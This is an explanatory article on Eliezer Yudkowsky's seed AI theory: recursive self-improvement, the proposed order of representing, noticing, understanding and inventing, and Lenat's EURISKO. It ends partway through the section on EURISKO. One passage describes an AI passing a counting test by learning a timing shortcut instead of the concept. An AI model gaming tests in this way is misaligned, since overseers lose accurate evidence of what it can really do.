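# Seed AI: self-improving programs and the order in which their abilities must come

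## What a seed AI is

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and rewrite itself. It starts with a primitive but general intelligence and takes over more of its own design as it improves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, coined the term in the late 1990s and worked out most of the theory in texts written between 1998 and 2002. He hoped to start a process of *recursive self-improvement*, in which improvements also make the AI better at finding further improvements.

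The older half of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument, which people still quote in Good's words.

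Good's argument begins with a machine that is already better at design than any person. He thought people would have to build the first such machine, and would need to know more about the human brain or human thought before they could. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Machines would then build its successors. J. S. Hall, writing on self-improving AI, supposes that people can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either the mind or its makers can go on improving without limit. Yudkowsky started from an earlier stage, asking what a machine could contribute to its own design while it was still much stupider than its programmers.

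### The texts

The term was in public use by September 1998, when Yudkowsky announced a half-finished web document of about 210 kilobytes, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on a futurist mailing list. The announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), lists "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of the document's joking alternative titles, and its sections include ones on seed AIs, self-enhancement and compilers that process themselves. Yudkowsky explained there that the philosopher Max More had challenged the claim that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level. In response, he tried to set down everything that would affect such an AI's course, and the material outgrew the page he was writing.

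A year later, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called for a seed AI "initially dumber than human" by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before a war with nanotechnology became possible. Yudkowsky wanted open-source volunteers and a new software industry to do the work. After the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was founded in July 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete because it now seemed that a small private team might be enough. No seed AI had been built by either date.

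Yudkowsky defined seed AI in *Re: AI* (1999), a reply of 24 November, after another list member, Rob Harris, had compared it to the evolution of life. Objecting as the inventor of the term, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it exhausts the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology.

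Harris then asked what "understand" could mean for a program. Yudkowsky's *Re: seed AI* (1999), sent two days after the definition, answers only with a link to the part of the web document on "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing". So "understand", the most demanding word in the definition, depended almost from the start on a theory about the order in which a mind acquires its abilities.

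Yudkowsky published a second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May 2000, and by 2001 he had moved the theory to *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length text on making AI benevolent, cites that work when it defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". The fullest statement of the theory is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long paper written in 2002 and published in 2007 in a collection on artificial general intelligence. It changes one word of the definition, replacing "self-improvement" with "self-modification". Academic writers have since taken up the idea. For instance, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys it as one branch of software engineering's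 long-standing interest in programs that improve themselves.

The definition of a seed AI changed between 1999 and 2001. Under the 1999 wording, a program becomes a seed AI only once it understands its own code. The later wording includes a program from its first day, when it may understand almost nothing, because its builders have designed it with the goal of self-understanding.

### A complete but primitive mind

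A seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense is minimal in its competence, but it may have many working parts. This is nearly the opposite of what the word "seed" suggests, which is something tiny, perhaps a few hundred lines of very clever code.

Yudkowsky based this on his view that human intelligence comes from many specialised subsystems that depend on one another. He compared them to organs, since removing the heart stops the body working instead of making it slightly less efficient. Half the parts of a mind would therefore give much less than half the intelligence. On this view, a builder has to include a crude version of every necessary subsystem from the beginning and get them working together as what Yudkowsky called a "complete but imbecilic mind". He thought the search for one simple essence of intelligence had been the central mistake of AI research.

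Building general intelligence first reverses the order in which human abilities evolved. Natural selection cannot plan, so our ancestors accumulated complicated special abilities, each of which had to be useful immediately, and general intelligence arrived last. The older parts of the brain have had little time to adapt to it. An AI project can aim for generality first and accept that the result will be bad at everything. As soon as the whole system works at all, developers can use its intelligence to help build the rest, and Yudkowsky wanted them to use as much of it as they could.

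On Yudkowsky's account, a young seed AI would at first be of very little use. It could work only on small parts of itself, where the programmers had explained the goal and supplied a clear measure of performance. But people do that kind of work badly because it bores them, while a program does not get bored and runs long chains of simple steps far faster. Yudkowsky's evidence was the optimising compiler, which turns human-readable source code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. A good programmer may still beat it on a short stretch of critical code, but hardly anyone writes machine instructions by hand any more. An AI could similarly improve on some of its programmers' work long before it was their equal overall.

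### No cheap way to reach AI

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that seed AI brings no benefit until there is some intelligence to put to use, so builders cannot get round the problem of general intelligence by leaving a small, unintelligent program to modify itself. He expected recursive self-improvement to follow from building a seed AI, and called it "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He also admitted a chicken-and-egg limit. Getting the whole system to run at all would be "a heroic feat in itself", and until it runs, the builders can draw only on what its separate pieces can do without deliberation.

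In *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, a mailing-list message from February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that about 80 per cent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into making that intelligence improve itself, and 10 per cent into making it friendly to people. Nobody had carried out such a project, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they fit the layout of the paper, which is mostly about how a general mind might work and covers seed AI only in its last part.

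Yudkowsky's warning against an unintelligent core is advice to AI builders about where to put their effort. It doesn't prove that a blind process must fail, so it shouldn't be used as a safety argument. Near the end of the same paper, he concedes that self-improvement could in theory take off without general cognition, because evolution produced intelligence without having any. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he went further and told safety designers to assume that a self-modifying system can start an open-ended growth in complexity before it has general intelligence. He explained the apparent contradiction by comparing it to planning a toll bridge, where whoever forecasts the revenue should assume half the expected traffic and whoever designs the girders should assume ten times as much.

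Yudkowsky also allowed unintelligent self-modification in the early work. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message about the plan in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, describes rules of thumb improving other rules of thumb in the background, as in Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, while the programmers build the mind itself. He did not expect the background process to produce the mind.

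### Weak and strong self-improvement

Many processes improve by building on their own earlier results. To distinguish what would be new about a seed AI, Yudkowsky divides any such process in the 2002 paper into an *improver*, which makes the changes, and a *content base*, the stock of results it works on. In *weak* self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while items in the content base help improve one another. In *strong* self-improvement, changes to the content base also make the improver more intelligent.

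An optimising compiler can speed itself up by compiling its own source code. Suppose a poorer compiler produced the first working copy, so that this copy gives correct results but runs slowly. Running it on its own source code produces a second copy, which does the same job faster. Running the second copy on the same source code produces a third that is identical to the second, because the first and second copies apply the same rules to the same text. (The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, tests for this by compiling the compiler three times and checking that the last two results match.) The compiler has become faster once but has gained no new optimisations. Its improver is a fixed list of rules, so this is weak self-improvement, and barely even that, because nothing accumulates.

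Yudkowsky had once made a more ambitious version of this compiler a large part of his plans. The "self-optimizing compiler" of *The Plan to Singularity*, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen, would have understood the logic of programs well enough to translate them, including its own code, between any two languages. He expected even this compiler to produce a superbly optimised design and perhaps some new tricks, but not a wholly new design.

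Biological evolution accumulates improvements. The improver is mutation and selection, and the content base is the genes of a population. Adaptations for language and intelligence made other adaptations possible and strengthened selection for more of the same, so change in the human line sped up, but mutation remained blind. Yudkowsky therefore classed evolution as weak self-improvement. The classification is not exact, because genomes can evolve so that minor mutations produce useful large-scale changes, and the content then affects how well the search goes. He acknowledged this "evolution of evolvability" but judged it a poor substitute for a designer who can plan several changes together.

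Human culture shows that a weak process can still be very fast. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, and the stock has grown exponentially while human brains have stayed much the same. Calling culture weak is the most debatable of Yudkowsky's classifications, because it depends on what counts as part of the improver. He counts only the brain, which culture has not had time to rebuild, and treats writing, algebra and computers as content. Yet these plainly make people better at finding things out, and someone who regards a scientist's notation and instruments as part of the improver would have to call culture strong.

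There is much less room for that dispute when an AI improves its own programming skill, because it uses that same skill to make the improvements. A version that programs better can find changes its predecessor missed, including changes to the parts that do the programming. According to Yudkowsky, once the AI has improved a component, it is partly the author of that component, so any later gain in its general intelligence, even one that came from the human programmers, gives it a chance to improve the component again. If it has worked on only a few small parts, this second round will be small too, and a third may never come.

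Let *C* be the size of the content base. In a simple weak process, *C* grows at the rate *kC*, where the constant *k* represents the improver's ability, so growth is exponential, as it is in culture. In a strong process, *k* depends on *C*, but the definition does not specify how. A strong process can therefore still be slow, and an AI that begins with *k* near zero will improve very slowly at first. If *k* then rises without limit, *C* eventually grows faster than any exponential curve. If *k* rises and levels off, growth returns to an ordinary exponential. Yudkowsky likewise concluded that the record of human culture sets neither a minimum speed for a seed AI's early stages nor a maximum for its later ones.

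### Who does the work at first

Many readers first encounter the idea on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. Its entry defines a seed AI as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". According to the page history of LessWrong's *seed ai*, that phrase was added in a revision. An earlier version gave a more accurate definition, calling it an AI that would act as the starting point for a recursively self-improving one.

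In the 2002 account, Yudkowsky expected that the programmers and the AI would both make improvements, but that the process would at first be "entirely dominated by the human programmers". In *Milestones for GISAI*, the first target after getting the parts to work separately is a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers choose its symbols and structure in advance, then debug the system until it completes the thought. An AI that could learn tic-tac-toe comes several milestones later.

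In the same message, Yudkowsky defined a "hard takeoff" as a climb in ability that requires no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. He added that the term does not refer to the moment when an AI begins to modify its own code. The wiki's definition conflates the two, so it describes the beginning of the project by the result hoped for at the end. This is partly excusable, because the November 1999 post describes the loop of redesign without mentioning a programmer.

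Given this correction, a system that people and the program improve together can still be a seed AI, so observers should watch how the division of labour between them shifts. Yudkowsky drew up several sequences of stages to describe that shift.

It also makes the order of abilities a practical matter, because the programmers must decide what to build first and what to leave to the AI. A program that cannot represent a design cannot compare two designs. If it can represent them but doesn't understand what a component is for, it can only try changes and keep the ones that score better, which is roughly what evolution does. Work on its ability to invent would be largely wasted until it had the earlier abilities. Yudkowsky thought an AI must first represent a thing, then notice its features, then understand it, and only then invent a better one. If he was wrong, and a program can invent useful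 changes to itself without understanding them, his warning about the unintelligent core is much weaker.

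## The proposed order: represent, notice, understand, invent

*Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) abbreviates "represent, notice, understand, invent" to RNUI. Its section on RNUI comes between one on assembling a model of the world and one on symbols and memory. A designer applies the four abilities to any kind of thing.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, applied the same idea to computer code, which is what a seed AI most needs to design. The AI must see the code and then form concepts about it before it can imagine new code that fits a concept. "Seeing" here covers both representing and noticing.

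### What each stage adds

To *represent* a design, a program must hold it in a form whose parts correspond to the parts of the real thing and behave as they do. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky imagined a research team that does not know how a processor adds and so tries to store every sum as a separate fact. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, this would take about eighteen billion billion entries, whereas a program that represents each number as a row of 32 bits needs only the rules for combining bits. He thought much of AI had made the team's mistake by storing knowledge as a web of labels, each containing only links to other labels. If someone renamed all the labels at random, nobody could work out which had meant "hamburger" and which "chair".

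To *notice* is to pick out a feature of the thing and make it available to the rest of the mind. At this stage, the feature has no purpose attached to it. In the May 2000 post, Yudkowsky compared such features to the edge of a knife, which the eye detects as a contrast between cells in the retina before the mind thinks about what a sharp edge is good for. A program could likewise notice that some code is modular, with parts that can change separately, without having modularity as a goal.

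To *understand* is to connect those features to what the whole thing does and is for. In the post's example, the AI examines code that plays tic-tac-toe and has to see how the individual lines and the larger structures correspond to the game.

To *invent* is to work in the other direction, from a purpose to details that would serve it. Yudkowsky used a red lemon to show how this might work in a mind. Someone who imagines one changes the colour but keeps the texture and curve of the skin, rather than picturing a flat red patch with a lemon's outline, because the mind alters one high-level feature and the details follow. He supposed that the detectors that pick out features in perception can also run in reverse to produce them in imagination. He acknowledged that neuroscientists at the time allowed for this but did not assert it.

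### A worked example

Suppose a program holds a sorted list of 1,000,000 account numbers. To look one up, it starts at the beginning and compares each number with the one it wants until it finds a match. If every account is equally likely to be looked up, a search takes about 500,000 comparisons on average. The program's task is to improve this routine.

The AI begins by representing the routine as a loop, with a list, a position that moves along it, a comparison and an exit. This lets it run the loop on a small imaginary list and follow what happens. If it represented the routine only as a string of characters, it could only alter characters, and nearly every alteration would break the routine.

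It then notices that each number in the list is larger than the one before, and that the loop makes no use of this. It can already make a small improvement by stopping the loop once the search passes the place where the wanted number would have been. That saves about half the work when the number is missing from the list, and nothing when it is present.

A much larger improvement depends on what the loop is for. A second loop might run along the same sorted list and add up the numbers. The two loops look almost identical, but skipping half the list speeds up the search and makes the sum wrong. The program has to understand that the search loop exists to find one item, and that visiting the other items is only a means to that end. It also has to know enough about the surrounding code to tell whether the list will always be sorted or has only been sorted so far.

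Now the program can work from the purpose and look for the comparison that rules out the most items. Comparing the wanted number with the middle item rules out half the list, the next comparison halves what remains, and so on. This method, called binary search, needs only about 20 comparisons for a million items, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is 1,048,576. The average scan needs roughly 25,000 times as many.

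Understanding would help even if the list were out of order. Sorting a million items takes very roughly 20 million comparisons, the same number as 40 slow searches. A program would sort the list first if it knew that its search routine would run thousands of times, but knowing only that the list is unsorted would give it no reason to do so.

### The argument in four steps

The case for the order comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

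1. A designer searches a space of possible designs that is too large for blind trial.
2. Noticing features cuts that space down to a size the designer can search.
3. Knowing what a part is for separates changes that are likely to help from changes that are likely to harm, before anyone tests them.
4. So useful invention needs representing, noticing and understanding to come first.

Yudkowsky supported the first premise by grading the kinds of choice a mind can face. A mind with twenty possible actions can model the result of each and take the best. It cannot do that when the action is a number anywhere between 0 and 1, or a pattern with many elements. Even seven lowercase letters can form about eight billion strings. Sixty symbols of program text, each from a set of thirty, can form about 4 × 10^88. Many of those strings are working search routines, but they are a vanishingly small share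 of the total.

The size of the search space does not by itself rule out a blind process, which can make a small change, keep it if the result is a little better, and repeat, without trying everything. Yudkowsky granted in the same paper that neural networks and simulated evolution can solve any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient" for the computing power available, which roughly means any problem where small changes bring small gains. The premise therefore also depends on his observation that flipping one random bit in a machine instruction usually does far more damage than a similar disturbance to a neural network. He explained that a programmer's thoughts can tolerate small changes, but the code is only their end product and has no history of surviving mutations. In the search example, likewise, a routine that jumps to the middle of the list and then discards the wrong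 half is most of the way to binary search, but it gives wrong answers and scores worse than the slow loop.

To illustrate the second premise, Yudkowsky described a game in which an AI must learn which objects open a lock. If the right objects are alternately red and green, no single region of colour contains them all, so a simple check for clustering finds nothing. An AI that already has the concepts "red" and "green" can describe the sequence as red, green, red, green, and a general detector for repetition will find the pattern.

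But the same concepts can also make an answer harder to find. He guessed that if the correct objects were those whose colours lay on the surface of a sphere in colour space, people would fail to form the right concept, even though the rule is easy to compute. They would instead divide the sphere into patches of familiar colours. Features narrow the search only along the dimensions they describe, so they may exclude the best design along with the bad ones.

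The third premise is easiest to see when an AI can pass a test without learning what the test was meant to teach. Yudkowsky considered teaching an AI the concept "five" by rewarding it for choosing groups of five billiard balls. If the AI takes a fixed time to process each ball, it could pass by learning the concept of things that take about 20 milliseconds to understand. It would then fail on faster hardware. In a real case he cited, researchers thought infants were responding to the number of objects, but a later experiment found that they were responding to the total length of the outlines. A program that knows why it is counting, and not just its score, has a reason to reject the 20-millisecond rule.

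The weak step in the argument is the conclusion that invention requires understanding. If testing uses few resources and the test closely matches the purpose, a program can try changes and discard the harmful ones. Understanding would save a great many tests, but the program could invent without it.

### Four grades of fit between a model and the world

"Understanding" is hard to observe, and it is tempting to credit a program with it too early. The 2002 paper offers a set of tests that help. Yudkowsky distinguished four increasingly strong *bindings* between a model and the thing it models:

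- A *sensory* binding exists when something in the model corresponds to something in the world. The search program might have an internal marker that is on when the list is in order.
- A *predictive* binding exists when the model also correctly forecasts what will happen. The program can tell in advance that finding the 700,000th item will take the slow loop 700,000 comparisons.
- A *decisive* binding exists when it can forecast the results of several given actions and choose the best. Offered three search routines, the program picks the fastest one for this list.
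- A *manipulative* binding exists when it can describe a result it wants and invent a series of actions that leads there. The program writes a routine that was not among the three.

He thought the sensory binding was the easiest to fake, because the correspondence may exist mostly in the mind of the programmer who named the marker, whereas tests of usefulness are harder to cheat.

The most important distinction for invention is between deciding and manipulating. Deciding by choosing from a list of options works only while the list is short. When the list is too long, a mind has to transform the goal itself into an action, most simply by reasoning backwards. It looks for something that would cause the result it wants, then for something that would cause that, until it reaches an action it can take.

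The bindings match the four stages only loosely. Representing and noticing give a sensory binding, and inventing is close to a manipulative one. Understanding has no exact counterpart. It should produce good predictions, but a program could predict the number of comparisons perfectly without knowing why anyone wants the account number. An observer can use the bindings to check most of what the RNUI order requires, but has to test separately whether the program knows what a part is for.

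### A sense for code

Yudkowsky proposed a *codic modality*, a built-in sense for code, for the noticing stage. He also called it a codic cortex, by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. In his view, all human programmers work without one. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, compared this to learning geometry, or rotating a solid object in the mind, without a visual cortex.

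According to the May 2000 post, human programmers read code line by line and build a logical argument about what the whole will do. Unless the program is very small, they lose track of how the lines relate to the program's overall purpose and reason instead about what they believe the code does. An AI with a codic modality would take in as much code at once as its working memory could hold, along with the code's features at every level.

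Yudkowsky gave the example of a null pointer. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds no valid address, so a program that follows one will typically crash. If a line follows a pointer without checking for null, the modality would register that as a feature of the line, much as the eye registers an edge. It would also register as a feature any guarantee by the rest of the program that the pointer is never null. An AI that noticed both features could see that the missing check is harmless.

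He thought even this was too rigid to count as real perception, and suggested running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to build a statistical picture of what it does. This would be evidence but not proof, because a list that was in order on all 1,100 runs might still be out of order on the next.

The modality would let the AI see code and visualise code it already had in mind, but would not write any. Yudkowsky held that a sense can do nothing by itself, and counts as a sense only inside a larger system that forms concepts from what it delivers. He therefore denied that an optimising compiler has a codic cortex, although it detects some of the same features. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet is not a "budgetary cortex", however well it represents a budget.

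IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through vast numbers of possible continuations. As Yudkowsky understood its design, it extracted features from single board positions but not from the tree of continuations as a whole, so it could not notice a pattern that recurred throughout the tree. Kasparov had no special chess sense either. He had an ordinary visual cortex, but he had formed extremely powerful concepts about what it showed him, so he could think about deep regularities in the game where the machine had to search. In the 1998 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a player combining the two, which could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in the fraction of a second before its next thought.

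Deep Blue still won the match. Chess suits a machine that notices little, because a player usually has only a few dozen legal moves and the rules define a win exactly. In the 2002 paper's terms, a decisive binding can achieve a lot in chess, but a programmer has no comparably short list of options to choose from.

The hard part of designing the modality is deciding what it should treat as the same. Yudkowsky drew his answer from research on colour vision. Human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, too few to tell apart all natural surfaces, which differ in about five to seven independent ways. But natural light varies in only three ways, so three kinds are just enough to correct for it, and a leaf looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. He concluded that a sense should be built around what stays constant when appearances change.

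Yudkowsky's test case for code was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds a number by calling itself to find the previous two, while an iterative program starts from the beginning and keeps adding. Although the two programs' texts look quite different, he wanted the modality to show them as one algorithm in two "orientations", as people see one chess pawn whichever way it tilts. The AI must also notice the orientation, or it would miss the improvement from the recursive version to the iterative one. To find the thirtieth number, the simplest recursive version makes about 2.7 million calls, while the iterative one needs about thirty additions.

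Yudkowsky became less optimistic about how soon an AI could have a sense for code. In a message of June 1999, he said that an AI needs no artificial world to learn in, because it is native to code, the richest environment of all. He wanted an equivalent for code of David Marr's account of vision as a series of layers that extract higher and higher features from a flat image. By 2002 he was recommending that developers start with simulated billiard balls or a large Go board. He ranked code as the hardest of the three because small changes to it have large effects. He now thought an AI was unlikely to have a sense for it in its early stages.

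A young seed AI would then have to start working on its own code much as people do, by slow reasoning. Human programmers have invented every classic algorithm that way, so invention does not require the codic modality, which at most makes it much faster.

### Three meanings of "must precede"

The claim that understanding must precede invention could be a claim about logic, about the order in which a mind develops, or about cost.

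Invention does not logically require understanding if "invention" means any process that produces a better design. Evolution does this without understanding the old design, and Yudkowsky never denied that. A defender could instead define invention as working from an imagined goal, as in a manipulative binding. The claim that invention requires understanding would then be true by definition, but it would no longer help us judge whether a program can improve itself through changes it does not understand.

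The order is easier to defend as a claim about development. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky traced how an AI might learn the concept "five". It learns that objects do not vanish, then that one peg cannot fill two holes, then how to match two groups with nothing left over. Finally, it learns to recognise a group that matches a remembered group of five. If the AI tried to learn all this in one step and got a wrong answer, it could not tell which part was at fault. Programmers could build in a counter instead. But a counter for billiard balls will not count groups of balls, or the AI's own thoughts, unless the programmers foresaw the need, and the AI cannot take it apart to make something new. If the AI built the concept itself, it can relax one condition to get "at most five" or "at least five" with little extra work.

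This supports an order within each subject the AI learns. It does not show that a whole mind must finish one stage before starting the next, and Yudkowsky's own plan did not work like that. Under his August 2001 milestones, programmers would write some concepts by hand, such as "three billiard balls", and later delete them to see whether the AI could form them again. He expected the AI to produce real sequences of thoughts from ready-made parts before it could form a concept as abstract as "number". The plan had three phases, and the AI would modify itself unintelligently in the first but not understand its own design until the second.

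The most defensible reading is that the proposed order saves effort. Let *p* be the share of random changes that improve a program, and *t* the effort needed to test one. Blind trial then takes *t*/*p* on average for each improvement. Suppose that a program first spends *u* on noticing features and understanding purposes, which raises the share of good changes among those it tries to *q*. It then takes *u* + *t*/*q* on average to find an improvement. Understanding therefore saves effort whenever *u* is smaller than *t*/*p* − *t*/*q*.

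Whether understanding is worth the time depends on how long each test takes and how often a random change helps. If a test takes one second and one random change in a thousand helps, blind trial finds an improvement in about 17 minutes, and a program that spends a day on understanding has wasted its time. If one change in a trillion helps, blind trial takes about 32,000 years. Faster computers shorten each test and so favour blind trial. But a program has to work out how a component works only once, and can use that understanding for many later changes.

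The value of *p* is also likely to fall as a program uses up its easy improvements. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 1998 when he wrote that an AI that does not understand its own architecture can only "optimize optimizers". With that understanding, it could write new abilities or better AIs. He thought that lacking this understanding would be the main bottleneck for a seed AI, and cited EURISKO's inability to program new domains as a precedent. He also suggested that this would be the last bottleneck before the AI went far beyond people, but called that just a guess.

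In the 2001 message, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but did not know whether they were necessary, because AIs have many advantages that people lack. His caution is right if the proposed order is read as a claim about efficiency, since an AI that can run a test a million times faster than a person may do well with methods that would be hopeless for the person.

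### Is code too dense for a sense?

Human senses work because the world is repetitive. One patch of a painted wall is much like the next, so we can see a white wall and discard nearly all the detail without harm. Code has much less to discard, because good programmers remove repetition on purpose and one wrong character can make a program crash or let an intruder in. If every detail matters, a sense for code would have to keep them all, which would make it no different from careful reasoning.

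Yudkowsky replied in the 2002 paper that a sense should not work equally well on every possible input. In the eye, only the light-sensitive cells can handle any pattern. The next layer compares the centre of each small area with its surroundings, which helps only because natural scenes are highly structured. He considered it a warning sign if a proposed sense for code would work equally well on every possible program. The programs people write are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and they reuse a modest stock of loops, data structures and conventions.

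This addresses the objection that code has no regularities for a sense to exploit, but it is less effective against the objection that details matter. A program that lists prime numbers correctly and one that makes a single mistake will look the same to anything that discards detail. There are also mathematical limits. For example, no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

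A sense for code could still supply quick guesses for slower reasoning to check. Yudkowsky proposed this division of labour for concepts in general. A background process that takes little computation looks for possible similarities, a more careful one verifies them, and a false hint does no damage. In the search example, the sense would suggest that the list is in order, and reasoning would have to establish that it always will be. The objection rules out a sense that an AI could trust on arbitrary code, but not a fallible one that works on ordinary code.

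A seed AI might move away from ordinary code, however. In the 2001 plan, it rewrites itself from a programming language into machine code of its own making, and each gain in efficiency could make the code less regular, which would make it harder for a sense for code to work. The AI would probably need to keep a readable version of itself alongside the one it runs, as human programmers keep source code alongside the compiled program.

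### Is the order copied from people?

An AI that perceives things, forms concepts and then thinks with them sounds a lot like a person. After a draft of the 2002 paper went online, Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked very similar to his picture of human intelligence, and asked whether he was keeping too close to the human design. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled answering that the alternative, which he called a "Completely Alien Mind Design", was probably too difficult for human engineers, who would not be able to understand something so alien while building it.

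By 2008 he considered this an excuse. He wrote that people who do not understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers because they cannot imagine departing from the example of a bird. If they understood flight, they could build the machine in almost any shape. He concluded that in 2002 he had still been attached to humanlike minds, even though he had thought of himself as an opponent of that approach.

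The more general idea of an *optimization process*, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, changed his mind. Until then he had worked with only two examples, human intelligence and natural selection, and had treated them as opposites. A third came from a science-fiction story he was writing, about a physical effect that selects outcomes without thinking or evolving. He then looked for what the three had in common. The resulting definition does not mention perception, concepts or understanding, so the RNUI order cannot be a law for everything that can find good designs. He still thought that natural selection and intelligence were almost completely different in a number of important ways, although some of the same concepts describe both.

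The essay criticises the 2002 paper's general approach but does not discuss the order of abilities by name. The criticism weakens the parts that Yudkowsky took from the brain, such as sensory modalities, mental imagery and feature detectors that run in reverse. A designer with none of these might still notice features and use them. The argument about the difficulty of finding working programs is mostly unaffected, because it depends on how many possible programs there are and how few of them work, which would be the same for an alien mind. Yudkowsky's reason for dropping his old reply also relies on part of the old order. He wrote that people can usually reconfigure whatever they genuinely understand, which puts the engineers' understanding before their invention.

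## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

Two decades before Yudkowsky wrote about seed AI, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began building EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules for making discoveries. He conceived it in 1976, and by 1982 he had tried it on eight subjects, including number theory, circuit design and a war game. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky as calling it "maybe" the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

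### AM, the forerunner

EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and several hundred heuristics. Heuristics are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success, and Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, called them "compiled hindsight".

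*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a heuristic that had AM take an interesting operation on two things and study what happens when both things are the same. This rule turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. Another heuristic recommended looking at the inverse of an interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. A third recommended looking at extreme cases, such as numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes.

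In one run of about an hour, AM defined 200 new concepts, and about half were reasonable mathematics. Then it began to produce rubbish, such as numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets and AM was now working on numbers. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly. He designed EURISKO to find new heuristics itself.

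### Rules that can work on rules

In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes how the program stores each concept as a *unit*, a named record divided into *slots*. The unit for set union, for instance, has a slot listing the classes it belongs to and a Worth slot containing 650, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a unit, with If slots for the conditions under which it applies, Then slots for what it does, and its own Worth. Each kind of slot also has a unit describing it.

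Because heuristics and concepts have the same form, one heuristic can operate on either. For example, the heuristic "If an operator has been used many times successfully, try to generalise it" applies equally well to multiplication and to another heuristic.

EURISKO runs in a loop:

1. It picks a topic, such as games. Each topic has an *agenda*, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them.
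2. It takes the highest-ranked task, which might be to find examples of some concept.
3. It gathers the heuristics attached to that concept and to more general ones, checks their If slots and carries out those that apply. They can fill in slots, create new units or add tasks to the agenda.
4. It records how long everything took and what came of it. If the task failed, it usually goes back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

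Lenat also stored this loop as units so that EURISKO could improve it, but every attempt produced bugs. EURISKO could rewrite many of its own rules, but it never successfully rewrote the procedure that ran them.

### How one heuristic changed

Lenat followed what happened to a heuristic called H12. EURISKO had used it successfully many times, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. One of H12's If slots held a set of conditions, joined by AND, that quickly tested whether the heuristic might be relevant. EURISKO made a copy with OR in place of AND.

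The copy passed the quick test much more often, but a second, stricter test showed that it was relevant no more often than the original, and it saved no noticeable time. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic, another was never to generalise the slot that held the quick test, and another was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so the program followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the rule about the quick test.

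In another case, EURISKO applied one of its heuristics to that same heuristic. The heuristic was to look for more specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time. The heuristic itself fitted that description, and EURISKO derived several narrower rules from it. A useful one was to look for *extreme* specialisations of anything that *usually* just takes up time.

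These changes improved the part of the program that makes improvements, so EURISKO had the form of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, but the gains were small. After the H12 episode, the program was better at avoiding one kind of bad edit but no better at generating good ones.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's most famous success was in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship has about 50 parameters, each with roughly ten possible values, so there are about 10^50 possible designs for a single ship. A fleet can contain up to 100 ships.

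Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the game and gave EURISKO a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the fleet and fought simulated battles, about 10,000 of them by Johnson's account. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed rules that would have favoured the winner. At first it made changes at random, but its rules soon favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. It also found a more general rule, that the best value for almost any parameter was just short of the most extreme one allowed.

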